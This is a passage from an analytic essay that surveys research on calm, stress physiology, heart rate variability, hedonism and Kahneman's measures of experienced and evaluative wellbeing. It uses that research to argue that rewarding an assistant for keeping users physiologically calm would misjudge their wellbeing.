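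The example supports monitoring the body, but it counts against rewarding calm. One of the danger signs Miller lists is an abnormally slow heartbeat, which a system that rewarded a slow pulse would score as success. A regulated body adjusts its heart rate to what it is doing, sometimes by raising it. It's also unclear why a bodily goal should matter morally apart from the person whose body it is, since a thermostat also keeps something within a set range and nobody owes it anything. Miller accepts that the person's wishes should sometimes prevail, as when someone with a terminal illness has refused further treatment.

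### How many people want a calm life

Most people say they would prefer a calm life to an exciting one. The polling company Gallup asked people around the world in 2020 which they would rather live. According to the World Happiness Report's *Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony* (2022), 74.3 percent chose calm, 17.4 percent chose excitement, and 8 percent said both. Calm led by at least 15 percentage points in 114 of the 116 countries and territories surveyed. Lomas and Crabtree report in *Calmness Linked to Higher Wellbeing in Older People* that 64 percent of adults under 35 preferred calm, compared with 86 percent of those aged 50 and over.

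The poll asked about a calm life, which people may have taken to mean a life without war, debt or a violent neighbour. The preference for calm was somewhat stronger in poorer countries, where people were also less likely to have felt calm the day before, which fits that interpretation. The poll also took place during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people may have associated excitement with more trouble.

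The same survey tested whether calm is associated with how highly people rate their own lives. Respondents rated their lives from 0 to 10 and answered three questions about calm, peace and balance. The table gives the simple correlation of each answer with the rating, then how much the ratings of people who answered yes and no differed after controlling for income, health, friendship and many other factors.

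| Question | Correlation with life rating | Difference in rating, other things equal |
|---|---|---|
| Did you feel calm during a lot of yesterday? | 0.11 | 0.02 points |
| Are the various aspects of your life in balance? | 0.25 | 0.37 points |
| Do you feel at peace with your life? | 0.25 | 0.46 points |

The 0.02 points for calm could easily be due to chance. They may also understate calm's importance, because the researchers also held yesterday's stress, worry and enjoyment constant, and calm could work partly through those. Lomas and Crabtree, who did not control for such feelings, found that people aged 65 and over who had felt calm rated their lives a full point higher than those who had not. They suggest that managing stress helps people age well, but good health could equally produce both the calm and the high rating. Either way, judging one's life good is much more closely linked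 to being at peace with it than to having a calm day, and a watch does not measure either of these.

People also differ in which pleasant feelings they want. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai uses the term "ideal affect" for the feelings people would like to have, as distinct from those they actually have. *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Knutson and Fung, 2006) found that European American students valued excited states more, and calm ones less, than students in Hong Kong did. Tsai traces part of the difference to people's aims. Excitement helps people influence others, while calm helps them notice what others want and adjust to it.

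In the Gallup data, however, East Asian countries showed no special preference for a calm life. Both findings may be right, since Tsai asked about feelings and Gallup asked about lives. The World Happiness Report also notes that most studies comparing feelings in East and West have relied on college students. For an assistant, differences between individuals matter more than how regions rank. Even if three quarters of users want a calm life, rewarding the assistant for calming them would steer the rest away from the life they prefer. It might also steer many of the majority away from the excitement they want on a Saturday night.

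### What lasting stress does to the body

The medical case for calm is strongest for stress that lasts months or years. *Slowing of Wound Healing by Psychological Stress* (Kiecolt-Glaser et al., 1995) compared 13 women who were caring for a relative with dementia with 13 women of similar age who were not. Each woman received a small wound in the arm, and the carers' wounds took about nine days longer to heal. *Psychological Stress and Susceptibility to the Common Cold* (Cohen, Tyrrell and Smith, 1991) reports an experiment in which 394 healthy volunteers were given cold viruses through the nose and then quarantined. About 27 percent of the least stressed developed a cold, compared with about 47 percent of the most stressed.

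*Blunted cardiovascular reactivity to psychological stress and prospective health* (O'Riordan, Howard and Gallagher, 2022) summarises forty years of research in which people whose heart rate and blood pressure rose most under stress were more likely to develop high blood pressure and hardened arteries later. Surges in blood pressure and stress hormones can damage the lining of the arteries, where fatty deposits begin to form. *Changes in Negative Emotions Across Five Weeks of HRV Biofeedback Intervention* reviews studies that link high resting heart rate variability to less worry and lower anxiety.

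This is a good reason to want less chronic stress, but a weaker reason to reward an assistant for lowering a user's pulse, because the carers in the wound study were under stress from a cause that a lower pulse would not remove. A few hours of paid help each week might have done more for them than a breathing exercise, although a watch would detect the effect of the exercise sooner.

### When more calm is not better

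A calmer body may not always be better, even if lasting stress harms people. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Kogan, Gruber and colleagues (2013) measured vagal tone in 231 adults with an average age of 40. Vagal tone is the strength of the vagus nerve's influence on the heart at rest, which researchers estimate from heart rate variability. People with moderate vagal tone were more satisfied with their lives and less depressed than people with either low or high tone.

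A curve of this kind has a simple form. If *W* is wellbeing and *H* is heart rate variability, then

*W* = *a* + *bH* − *cH*²

where *b* and *c* are positive. Wellbeing rises with *H* at first, peaks at *H* = *b*/2*c*, and then falls. A reward that keeps growing with *H* would be a fair guide below the peak and would point the wrong way above it.

Later work partly supports the curve. *Vagal activity is quadratically related to prosocial traits* (2014) reports that people with too much or too little vagal activity were also less kind and helpful, even when strangers judged them. In *Gender Matters* (2021), Spangler, Dunn and colleagues measured the heart rate variability of 305 students at rest for five minutes. Women with moderate variability reported the most positive feeling and the fewest symptoms of depression. Among the men there was no curve, and positive feeling rose with variability.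 The effects were small, and the researchers used a lenient statistical test that looked for effects only in the predicted direction. They suggest that very high variability in some women reflects the effort of coping with low mood, but they call this speculative.

In a larger study, *Vagally-Mediated Heart Rate Variability and Indices of Well-Being*, Sloan, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) examined 967 middle-aged and older Americans. Resting heart rate variability was unrelated to their positive feelings, life satisfaction or sense of purpose. Higher variability was associated with slightly less negative feeling, but explained only about 1 percent of the differences between people. The study tested only for linear relationships, and such tests can miss a curve that rises and then falls, so the result does not refute Kogan and colleagues. It does make a strong upward trend unlikely. Sloan and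 colleagues also object to the common argument that because the vagus nerve restrains the heart, a person with an active vagus must be good at restraining emotion. Handling an emotion involves judging a situation and deciding what to do about it, which the vagus nerve does not do.

All these studies compare different people, and none of them shows what happens when one person's variability goes up. The curve is a reason not to assume that higher variability is always better, but developers can't use it to decide where to stop raising it.

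Resting calm is also different from staying calm when something happens. *Psychological stress reactivity and future health and disease outcomes* (Turner, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 47 papers that measured healthy adults' responses to a stressful task and followed them for one to 23 years. Strong responses predicted risk factors for heart disease. Weak or "blunted" responses, which researchers had assumed for decades were harmless or even protective, predicted obesity, depression, anxiety, more frequent illness and poorer thinking.

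There are reasons to discount these findings somewhat. Of the 263 results in the review, 180 showed no significant link. The remaining 32 percent is well above the roughly 5 percent expected by chance, but journals favour positive results. The 23 studies that O'Riordan and colleagues reviewed can't show how common the harm is, because their review included only studies in which blunted responses had predicted something bad. Newer results are mixed. *Psychobiological reactivity to acute psychological stress as a predictor of cardiovascular disease* (Chauntry, Moore and colleagues, 2025) followed 957 adults with an average age of 69 for about eight years. Those whose diastolic blood pressure (the pressure between heartbeats) responded least to stress died at nearly twice the rate of those with a moderate response, though the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.03 to 3.56. However,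 blunted responses did not predict heart disease, and on one saliva measure, people with either blunted or exaggerated responses were less likely to die.

Weak responses to stress are probably more often a sign of trouble than a cause of it. A depressed person may not try very hard at mental arithmetic in a laboratory, so her heart rate rises little. The research therefore doesn't show that calming people makes them ill, but it does show that developers shouldn't treat a user's flat pulse during bad news as a good sign.

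### Four people with a slow pulse

A watch could show low arousal in someone meditating, a hospital patient under sedation, a prisoner ten years into a life sentence who no longer thinks about getting out, and a person with depression to whom nothing seems to matter much.

| Person | How they feel | What happens if something important comes up | Whether they would keep the state if they could choose |
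|---|---|---|---|
| Meditator | Peaceful | She gets up and deals with it | Yes, and she can stop at any time |
| Sedated patient | Drowsy, or nothing at all | Little, until the drug wears off | For the operation, but not for life |
| Resigned prisoner | Perhaps content | He responds to events inside the walls | Probably not, if release seemed possible |
| Depressed person | Empty | Less than it once would have | No |

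Better measurement could separate some of them. *Changes in Negative Emotions Across Five Weeks of HRV Biofeedback Intervention* notes that heart rate variability is generally reduced in major depression, so a system that tracked it as well as pulse might detect a difference. Measuring responses to a challenge might also help. People with depression tend to show weaker heart responses to stressful tasks, according to *Neurobiology and systems biology of stress resilience*, whereas *Psychological risk factors and cardiovascular disease* describes the healthy pattern as high vagal activity at rest and a moderate drop in response to demands. If all four had to give a speech, the meditator's heart would probably speed up and then settle, while the depressed person's might barely change. But these patterns are averages and would often mislead about an individual. The meditator might not even stand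 out at rest, since Tisdell, Lukic and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Effects of Heart Rhythm Meditation on Vagal Tone and Well-being* that studies of meditation on the normal breath have had mixed results for vagal tone.

A drug can quiet the body without improving mood. Massaccesi, Willeit and colleagues (2022) found that when an opioid weakened people's hormonal response to stress, their mood was worse (*Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood*). A system that used this hormonal response to score wellbeing would have recorded an improvement.

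The prisoner is the hardest case for any sensor because he may feel as peaceful as the meditator, and his heart may respond to a speech exactly as hers does. But she can leave the room and he can't, and he made his peace because he had no other option. His beliefs about his situation are presumably stored in his brain, so part of the difference is bodily in a wide sense, but the locked door is outside his body. Philosophers disagree about whether the locked door makes his life worse even when he doesn't mind it.

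### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's best-known argument on the subject, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), begins with an imagined machine that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person likes. Someone in a tank, connected to the machine, believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses her experiences two years at a time, and while inside she doesn't know that they aren't real. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay out.

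1. If only a person's experiences make her life go well or badly for her, then plugging in would be best for her whenever the machine offers better experiences than her life does.
2. Plugging in would not always be best for her, because she would miss out on actually doing things, being a certain kind of person, and being in contact with reality.
3. So experiences are not all that makes her life go well or badly.

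Hedonists usually dispute the second step. Some think people recoil from the machine because they fear it will break down, or because they dislike any drastic change. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested the explanation about change in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and to say whether they would want to leave. When he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, nearly nine in ten chose to stay. When he told them only that their real life was different from the one they knew, close to half chose to stay.

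This weakens Nozick's argument, since more people should have left if they cared a great deal about reality. But dislike of change now inclined people to stay in the machine, and about half of those students still wanted to leave a life they had no complaint about. Hedonists also reply that caring about the truth usually leads to more pleasure, because people with false beliefs run into trouble, so we may have learned to value truth for itself when it is only useful. That could explain the intuition without showing it to be wrong. People's concern for their children's health has a similar origin, and few would stop caring if they learned this.

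Nozick's experience machine is a bigger problem for a defender of physiological calm than for a hedonist. The machine offers the excitement of discovery and the warmth of friendship as well as peace. Few people would choose a machine that offered only physiological calm, even if they think experience is all that matters.

### People who have learned to want little

In several works from the 1980s on, the economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they can't have. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of widows did. Sen thought the widows, whose society gave them very little, had come to regard their condition as normal.

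1. People often adapt to lasting deprivation, so that they feel content or at least not distressed.
2. Their hunger, illness or lack of freedom is still bad for them.
3. If feelings settled how well a life goes, then it would stop being bad for them once they had fully adapted.
4. So feelings do not settle how well a life goes.

The hedonist can answer that adaptation is rarely complete, and the Gallup survey gives this some support. The share of people in a country who said their lives were in balance had a correlation of 0.69 with income per head, and the share who felt at peace with their lives had a correlation of 0.48, so deprivation is reflected in how people feel. But the correlation was only 0.25 for having felt calm the day before, which makes calm the weakest of the three measures as a sign that a country is poor.

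The body may adapt as well. Brindle, Pearson and Ginty (2022), in *Adverse childhood experiences (ACEs) relate to blunted cardiovascular and cortisol reactivity*, combined 37 sources and found that people who had suffered abuse, neglect or similar hardship as children tended to have weaker responses to stress in the laboratory. *Life event stress is associated with blunted cardiovascular responding* reports a similar pattern for stressful events later in life. Weaker responses are not contentment, so this differs from Sen's kind of adaptation, but it would have the same effect on a calm score, because people who had been through the most hardship could appear the least disturbed by new stress.

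Hedonists also point out that adaptation spares people suffering. It would be cruel to stir up the prisoner's longing for freedom if nobody could release him. Sen's argument is consistent with leaving that longing alone, since it holds only that the prisoner's peace is not a reason to keep him locked up.

The most persuasive hedonist reply is that the prisoner is worse off because he is missing the pleasures of friends, work and a family, which he would have outside. A hedonist can therefore condemn the prison by appealing only to feelings. The reply may well rescue hedonism, but it depends on comparing the life someone has with one he could have had, and a reward for calm involves no such comparison. A worker who accepted years ago that her employer would always underpay her would have steadier readings than a colleague who found out tonight, and the assistant would earn no extra reward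 for telling the first worker that she could claim the money.

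## Experienced and evaluative wellbeing

Hedonists and their critics disagree about whether feelings are all that make a life good. Researchers who measure wellbeing have a more practical disagreement, over whether to ask people how they feel right now or how their lives are going. The first question measures experienced wellbeing and the second measures evaluative wellbeing. An assistant that made people feel better from moment to moment would directly improve only experienced wellbeing, so the case for it depends on how much the two differ and which matters more. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued for years in favor of measuring experienced wellbeing, but later doubted that it was what people want.

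### Adding up moments

Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, proposed working out how happy someone has been from a dense record of how good or bad each moment was. The ratings are still subjective. He called the result objective because a fixed rule combines them, so the person doesn't have to sum up the period herself. The idea goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 imagined a machine that continuously plotted a person's pleasure, so that the area under the curve gave the quantity of happiness. If *u*(*t*) is the rating at time *t*, with 0 for a neutral moment, the total for a period of length *T* is

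*U* = ∫₀ᵀ *u*(*t*) d*t*

and objective happiness over the period is the average, *U*/*T*. Suppose someone spends two hours at a dinner she rates +3 and one hour on a stalled train she rates −4. Her total is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, and her average is about 0.67.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argue in *Back to Bentham?* that such a sum makes sense only if the scale has a constant zero, a state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They compare it to temperature. If you put your hands in two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral feeling is the same in each hand even though the water temperatures differ.

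The economist Ivan Mitrouchev is less sure that this works over years. In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (2023), he gives the example of someone who has become rich enough to eat caviar and no longer gets the same pleasure from tuna. If she does enjoy tuna less, this isn't a problem for the theory, because her lower rating is correct. But she may enjoy it as much as ever and rate it more strictly, and we can't tell which has happened from her ratings alone.

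Adding across time needs further rules. A stretch of neutral time must leave the total unchanged. Raising the rating of any moment must never lower the total. And if one part of a period changes for the better, the whole must get better too, whatever came before or after it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin prove that anyone who accepts these rules has to rank periods by the integral

*U* = ∫₀ᵀ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*

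where *v* converts ratings into units that can be added. The conversion is necessary because a rating of −6 need not be twice as bad as −3. If one minute at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3, then *v*(−5) is twice *v*(−3).

The integral ignores order, so two days with the same number of hours at each level count as equally good. Mitrouchev objects with the example of John, who rates a football match 6 and the beer afterwards 7. If he drinks first, he rates the beer 5 and the match, played on a full stomach, −3, so his total falls from 13 to 2. But this is consistent with the rule, because drinking first changes the ratings themselves, and the rule ignores only their order.

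A whole life is a harder case. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, see no compelling reason why it should matter whether a woman was happier in her thirties or her forties. Many people would say the order matters when comparing a life that climbs out of misery with one that sinks into it, even if both contained the same moments. *Back to Kahneman*, a later article on the theory, points out that an episode can be scored separately only if it is fully independent of whatever else it might be combined with, and few episodes may be.

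The proof shows how to add up moments but doesn't establish that moments are what counts. Kahneman and colleagues explicitly say that their analysis applies once someone has decided, on other grounds, that pleasure and pain are the right standard for the case at hand. That standard is much easier to accept for a choice between two painkillers than for a decision about having a child.

### What memory does to an episode

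Asking people afterwards how good or bad an experience was would be far simpler, but in a series of experiments, Kahneman and his collaborators found that how long the experience lasted had little effect on people's answers.

In the best-known experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds, during which the experimenter secretly let the water warm to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but, for most people, less so. Participants rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell clearly at the end of the long trial, it averaged 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. The experimenter then told everyone they would repeat one of the trials and let them choose which. Of those 21 people, 17 chose the long trial, compared with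 5 of the 11 who had felt little improvement.

Most people chose the longer trial, which contained all the pain of the shorter one plus half a minute more. They had not enjoyed the ending, since they all pulled their hand out as soon as they could, and their relief was stronger after the short trial. Most of them knew which trial had lasted longer. When researchers described a long and a short trial and asked people to compare them directly, nearly everyone picked the short one, so it is reasonable to call the original choice a mistake by people's own standards.

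The pattern also appears in hospital. Patients in Toronto rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, and later rated the total amount of pain they had felt. The average of their pain at its worst and in the last moments predicted the later rating well (a correlation of 0.67). The length of the procedure barely predicted it (0.03), although some procedures lasted much longer than others. Kahneman and his collaborators call the reliance on the worst (or best) and final moments the "peak-end rule", and the disregard of length "duration neglect".

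Suppose two people at the dentist rate their pain from 0 to 10 every minute. The second has the same pain as the first, then four more minutes of milder pain.

| | Visit A | Visit B |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in each minute | 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| Total pain | 38 | 52 |
| Remembered pain, (peak + end) / 2 | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 | (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 |
| Average pain per minute | 6.3 | 5.2 |

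Visit B involves more total discomfort than visit A but is remembered as better. Because B includes the whole of A and then adds more discomfort, comparing their totals requires no delicate assumption about units. B's average discomfort, however, is lower than A's, so ranking the visits by average gives the same order as memory. Kahneman's definition of objective happiness as an average is therefore safe only for comparing periods of equal length, such as two waking days. A developer who scored an assistant by a user's average discomfort per minute of conversation would reward it for adding mildly unpleasant minutes at the end.

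Doctors tried something close to visit B in a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. In a randomly chosen half of them, they left the instrument in place for about a minute longer than necessary. The extra minute was uncomfortable but for many patients less painful than what came before, and those patients remembered the procedure as less bad. The researchers hoped that a better memory would make people more willing to return for another examination. Someone who cares only about the sum of moments could approve of the extra minute, since catching a cancer early may prevent much more pain than the minute adds. But that depends on what happens years later, which neither the patient's pain during the minute nor her rating afterwards measures.

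All these episodes were short, passively experienced, and either pleasant or unpleasant throughout. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that the exact pattern may be peculiar to such situations, so it would be rash to conclude that people judge a marriage by its best and last days. The experiments are also stronger evidence against asking people how much pain they felt in total, a sum they get wrong, than against asking how satisfied they are with their lives. Life satisfaction is a judgement, and someone can reasonably base it partly on things that were never pleasant.

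### Measuring a day

Experience sampling, which Siepe and colleagues used with their Dutch students, avoids relying on memory by asking people how they feel at the time. With enough answers from random moments, researchers can estimate the integral without Edgeworth's machine. If a fifth of a woman's answers are below zero, she probably spends about a fifth of her waking time feeling bad.

Experience sampling is expensive and tiresome for participants, so Kahneman and four colleagues developed the day reconstruction method as a substitute. Participants divide the previous day into episodes. For each episode, they write down when it began and ended, what they were doing, where they were and who they were with, then rate how strongly they felt each of several emotions from 0 to 6. Recalling the details first is supposed to help them remember their feelings more accurately. Capra and Kniesner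 (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, warn that the method still relies on memory, so the peak-end rule could distort the rating of each episode. But Kahneman and Riis report that it reproduces the daily ups and downs found with experience sampling.

In the first large study, 1,018 working women in Texas reconstructed a day. Their enjoyment averaged 4.68 when socialising with friends, 2.97 when commuting alone and 2.15 when their only activity was dealing with their boss. The natural way to raise these scores is to change how people spend their time. If a woman swapped an hour of commuting for an hour with friends, and each hour was as enjoyable as average, her average enjoyment over a 16-hour day would rise by (4.68 − 2.97) / 16, or about 0.11 points. An assistant might achieve this by helping her get permission to work from home on Fridays, without discussing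 her feelings.

The women also rated their lives as a whole, and these ratings correlated at 0.38 with how they had felt on the day they described. The correlation with their usual feelings is probably higher, because one day is a small sample of a life. But some circumstances affected the two measures differently. Income correlated at 0.20 with life satisfaction and only 0.05 with enjoyment during the day. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women but felt slightly better from moment to moment.

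The National Research Council's *Conceptualizing Experienced (or Hedonic) Well-Being* (2013) also reviewed studies that followed people through major events, and found that experienced and evaluative wellbeing followed different patterns for almost every event. After the birth of a child, they could move in opposite directions. Time spent with children tends to rate poorly in studies of daily feeling, while parents' judgements of what children add to their lives are largely positive. The review recommended measuring life evaluation, pleasant feeling and unpleasant feeling separately, because pleasant and unpleasant feeling are also partly independent. Still, Kahneman told Gallup that "nobody claims" life evaluation and emotional wellbeing "are independent."

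### What money does to each

The best-known evidence that the two measures diverge concerns income, and researchers have since revised it. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. People's ratings of their lives rose with income across the whole range, but their emotional wellbeing rose only up to about $75,000 a year. They concluded that a high income buys life satisfaction but not happiness.

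Their measure of emotional wellbeing came from yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had felt a lot of worry or enjoyment. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, instead used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" They gave 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Affect rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so an increase from $30,000 to $60,000 was associated with the same improvement as one from $100,000 to $200,000, and there was no sign of a plateau at $75,000. Life satisfaction rose in the same way, but its correlation with log income was stronger, at 0.17 compared with 0.09 for affect.

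Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they divided people at each income level by how happy they were. Among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all. Among people near the middle of the happiness range, it kept rising steadily, and among the happiest 30 percent it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

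They traced Kahneman and Deaton's earlier result to its yes-or-no questions. People with high incomes already scored 89 percent of the maximum for positive feeling, so the questions could detect people becoming less miserable but had little room to show happy people becoming happier. Kahneman and Deaton had therefore measured unhappiness, though they described it as happiness. Deaton took no part in the reanalysis.

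| Study | How affect changed with income | How life evaluation changed with income |
|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Deaton | Rose to about $75,000, then levelled off | Kept rising |
| Killingsworth | Kept rising | Kept rising, with a stronger correlation |
| Killingsworth and colleagues | Levelled off near $100,000 for the least happy; kept rising for the rest | Outside the reanalysis |

The joint paper corrected a claim about affect and left the finding about life evaluation unchanged. Both measures now appear to rise with income, one more strongly than the other, which is a weaker contrast than the famous conclusion suggested. The effects on affect are also small, with median happiness differing by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. These figures compare richer and poorer people, so they can't show what a pay rise would do for anyone, and Killingsworth's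 sample was not nationally representative.

Killingsworth also asked people how much control they felt they had over their lives. Their answers could statistically account for 74 percent of the link between income and affect. If that reflects cause and effect, much of money's effect on people's feelings comes from the control it gives them, and calming them would be a poor substitute for that control.

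### Which of them counts

Kahneman's early argument for measuring wellbeing moment by moment was that people live their lives in moments. Kahneman and Riis describe an "experiencing self", which goes through about 20,000 moments in a waking day, and a "remembering self", which keeps a few of them and answers the researcher's questions. In their example, a music lover happily listens to a long symphony until a scratch near the end of the disc makes a shocking noise. She may say the noise ruined the experience, but it ruined only her memory of it, because she had already enjoyed half an hour of music.

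Kahneman and Riis extended the argument to whole countries. In surveys from the 1990s, Americans were more satisfied with their lives than the French, and the gap was about as large as the one between employed and unemployed Americans. Kahneman and Riis found it hard to believe that an ordinary French worker felt as bad as an unemployed American. The French also rated their health much worse than Americans did, though they lived three years longer. Among 18 rich Western countries, average self-rated health had almost no correlation with adult life expectancy (−0.03) but a very high correlation with life satisfaction (0.85). People in some countries may simply answer surveys more positively. This remained a conjecture because Kahneman and Riis had no comparable data on how the French felt from day to day, but it is a good reason to be cautious when comparing satisfaction between cultures.

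Life satisfaction questions have other weaknesses. The legal scholar Matthew Adler points out that people use the scale differently, so one person's 7 may describe the same life as another's 9. In *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* (2013), he adds that people want different things from life, and that they may evaluate their lives wrongly or fail to convey what they think. People can also give too much weight to whatever is on their mind. Someone who has just answered questions about her salary may judge her whole life by it, an error Kahneman called the focusing illusion. People who have adapted to deprivation can rate their lives highly as well as feel content, so Sen's objection applies to evaluations too.

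By the time he wrote with Riis, Kahneman had dropped his earlier view that evaluations are just flawed measures of experience. He now accepted that momentary experience was not enough, because people also care about the story of their lives and act on it. For instance, one study of holidays found that the enjoyment people remembered predicted whether they wanted to repeat the trip, while the enjoyment they had reported at the time did not.

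In 2018 he went further and told the newspaper Haaretz that "people don't want to be happy the way I've defined the term". He said they want to be satisfied with their lives, and that he had spent years developing tools to promote something most of them aren't interested in. Headlines announced that he had given up on happiness. He later explained that he had become baffled and moved on to other problems, and had not adopted life satisfaction in its place.

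Kahneman's reason for doubt is weaker than it looks, given his own experiments. People wanted to repeat the longer trial in cold water, and he did not conclude that the extra pain was good for them. Wanting a satisfying life story could be a similar mistake on a larger scale. When the economist Paul Dolan put a version of this objection to him in 2022, Kahneman answered that he didn't know what it would mean to maximise experience over the long run, and that people's long-term decisions aim at something else. But people abandon the longer trial when they see the two trials described side by side, whereas many would still choose to finish a gruelling doctorate after a careful explanation of how many unpleasant days it involves, which makes that preference harder to dismiss as an error of memory.

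Other writers think both measures are at best evidence of something else. For Adler, one candidate is how far a person has realised her preferences, which can concern things outside her own mind. If a mother wants her son to be safe and doesn't know he is in danger, her mood and life satisfaction may both be excellent even though her preference is unmet. Adler therefore considers surveys of feeling and satisfaction poor evidence of whether people have what they want, and would rather ask about their preferences directly. He allows that good experiences may be one part of wellbeing, but notes that it is highly controversial to claim they are all of it, partly for the reasons the experience machine illustrates.

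Another candidate is a life with purpose, close relationships and full use of one's abilities, which psychologists often call eudaimonic wellbeing, after Aristotle's word for a flourishing life. Kahneman and Riis try to bring it into the moment-based account. People know when they are absorbed in something and when they are wasting time, so researchers could sample engagement and futility as they sample pleasure. This would capture how it feels to do something worthwhile, but it would give the same score to a scientist who makes a discovery and one who is equally absorbed in analysing data that a colleague has faked.

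### What people choose when happiness has a price

If people cared only about how they feel, they would choose whatever they expected to make them feel best. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones tested this by asking people both what they would choose and what would make them happier. One scenario offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 that left time for about seven and a half hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and less sleep. People usually chose the option they expected to be better for their wellbeing, but there were systematic exceptions. Expected sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all helped explain people's choices, even after accounting for the wellbeing they predicted for themselves.

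Choices between hypothetical jobs have no consequences, so the economists next studied a real decision. American medical students rank the hospital programmes where they would like to train, and a national system uses these rankings to assign them to places. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 561 students, taken shortly after they submitted their rankings. The students also ranked the programmes by how happy and how satisfied with life they expected to be in each, and rated features such as prestige.

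The researchers then worked out how much of one feature a student would give up for another, first from the submitted choices and then from each measure of wellbeing. The trade-offs differed substantially. Those based on expected life satisfaction were closer to those based on the real choices than those based on expected happiness were, even when the researchers added up the happiness expected over time. Trade-offs based on several measures of wellbeing combined were no closer than those based on life satisfaction alone.

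Both studies used people's predictions, which are often wrong. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) note that people underestimate how far they will get used to new circumstances, and they treat this as a reason to trust measured experience over preferences. But bad predictions can't easily explain these results, because a student who ranks a prestigious hospital first while expecting to be happier elsewhere has gone against her own forecast, whether or not it is right. Perhaps she gave in to her parents or to the wish to impress her classmates. Or perhaps she wants to become an excellent surgeon and accepts that this will mean some miserable years. UCLA Anderson Review's *The unhappy quest for a happiness index* describes a possibility raised by Benjamin's group, that such choices aren't mistakes and scientists have misunderstood what people want.

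The results make it hard to justify an objective based on momentary affect by saying that it gives people what they want. An assistant with that objective would have advised some of these students to change their rankings. The results don't prove that purpose or status makes anyone's life better.

### What this means for an assistant that improves moments

Someone who thinks wellbeing depends only on how each moment feels has the best reason to want an assistant to improve those moments. But on that theory every moment in a life counts, and a reward based on the ten minutes after a reply leaves out almost all of them. The case of the underpaid worker shows how much it can leave out. Suppose claiming her money makes her worry for two hours a day over three weeks, and lowers her affect during those hours by 10 points on a 100-point scale. Her total loss is 2 × 21 × 10 = 420 point-hours.

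Suppose also that her claim leads to correct pay from then on, which raises her household income by 10 percent. If the small association in the smartphone data were causal, this would improve her affect by only about 0.17 points, but that adds up to nearly 2,000 point-hours over two years of 16-hour days. The estimate is rough, and she might lose the claim. Still, someone who counts only moment-to-moment feelings could want the assistant to give advice that a reward for calm would penalise tonight.

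For someone who trusts people's own judgement of their lives, affect is only partial evidence of wellbeing. A run of bad days usually lowers life satisfaction, so an assistant should take it into account. But the worker may look back on the claim with pride even though nearly every hour of it was unpleasant. A life satisfaction rating would be too blunt to score the assistant's individual replies, because one conversation rarely changes it and many other things do. Asking people months later how particular advice turned out is a more promising way to use their judgement.

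On the view that preferences matter, the assistant should obviously find out what she wants. She came to it to learn what to do about the missing pay. Helping her with that satisfies her preference whether or not she feels any better, and distracting her doesn't, even if the distraction works.

Calm is narrower than what these researchers wanted to measure. Kahneman's integral adds up valence and leaves out arousal. Neither the Texas study nor Killingsworth's asked about calm. The Texas study scored pleasant feeling by how much happiness, warmth or friendliness, and enjoyment the women felt, and Killingsworth's list of pleasant feelings was confident, good, inspired, interested and proud.

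In *Preface*, the introduction to a 1999 book on the psychology of pleasure and pain, Kahneman, Diener and Schwarz predicted that reports and bodily measurements taken in real time would eventually set the standard for measuring wellbeing. Kahneman and Riis thought the most promising bodily signal was a difference in electrical activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain. They chose it because research had linked it to the balance of good and bad feeling and to whether a person is inclined to approach or avoid something, neither of which a slow pulse indicates.

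They also suggested asking people whether they would like their present situation to continue or are impatient for it to end. The women in Texas felt at least slightly impatient 55 percent of the time. This question works for both quiet pleasure and intense concentration, and it can detect boredom, which a heart monitor may register as calm. For example, someone who has waited two hours in an airport lounge may be relaxed but very impatient to leave.

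## What anger is good for

Many psychologists think anger does quite a lot for people. Some argue that it helps them get past obstacles, others that it makes them treat each other better. The third premise of the case for calm assumes that anger does little for people. If that were true, an assistant trained to keep people calm would plainly benefit them, since most people who feel angry would like the feeling to go away.

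### Blocked goals and undervalued interests

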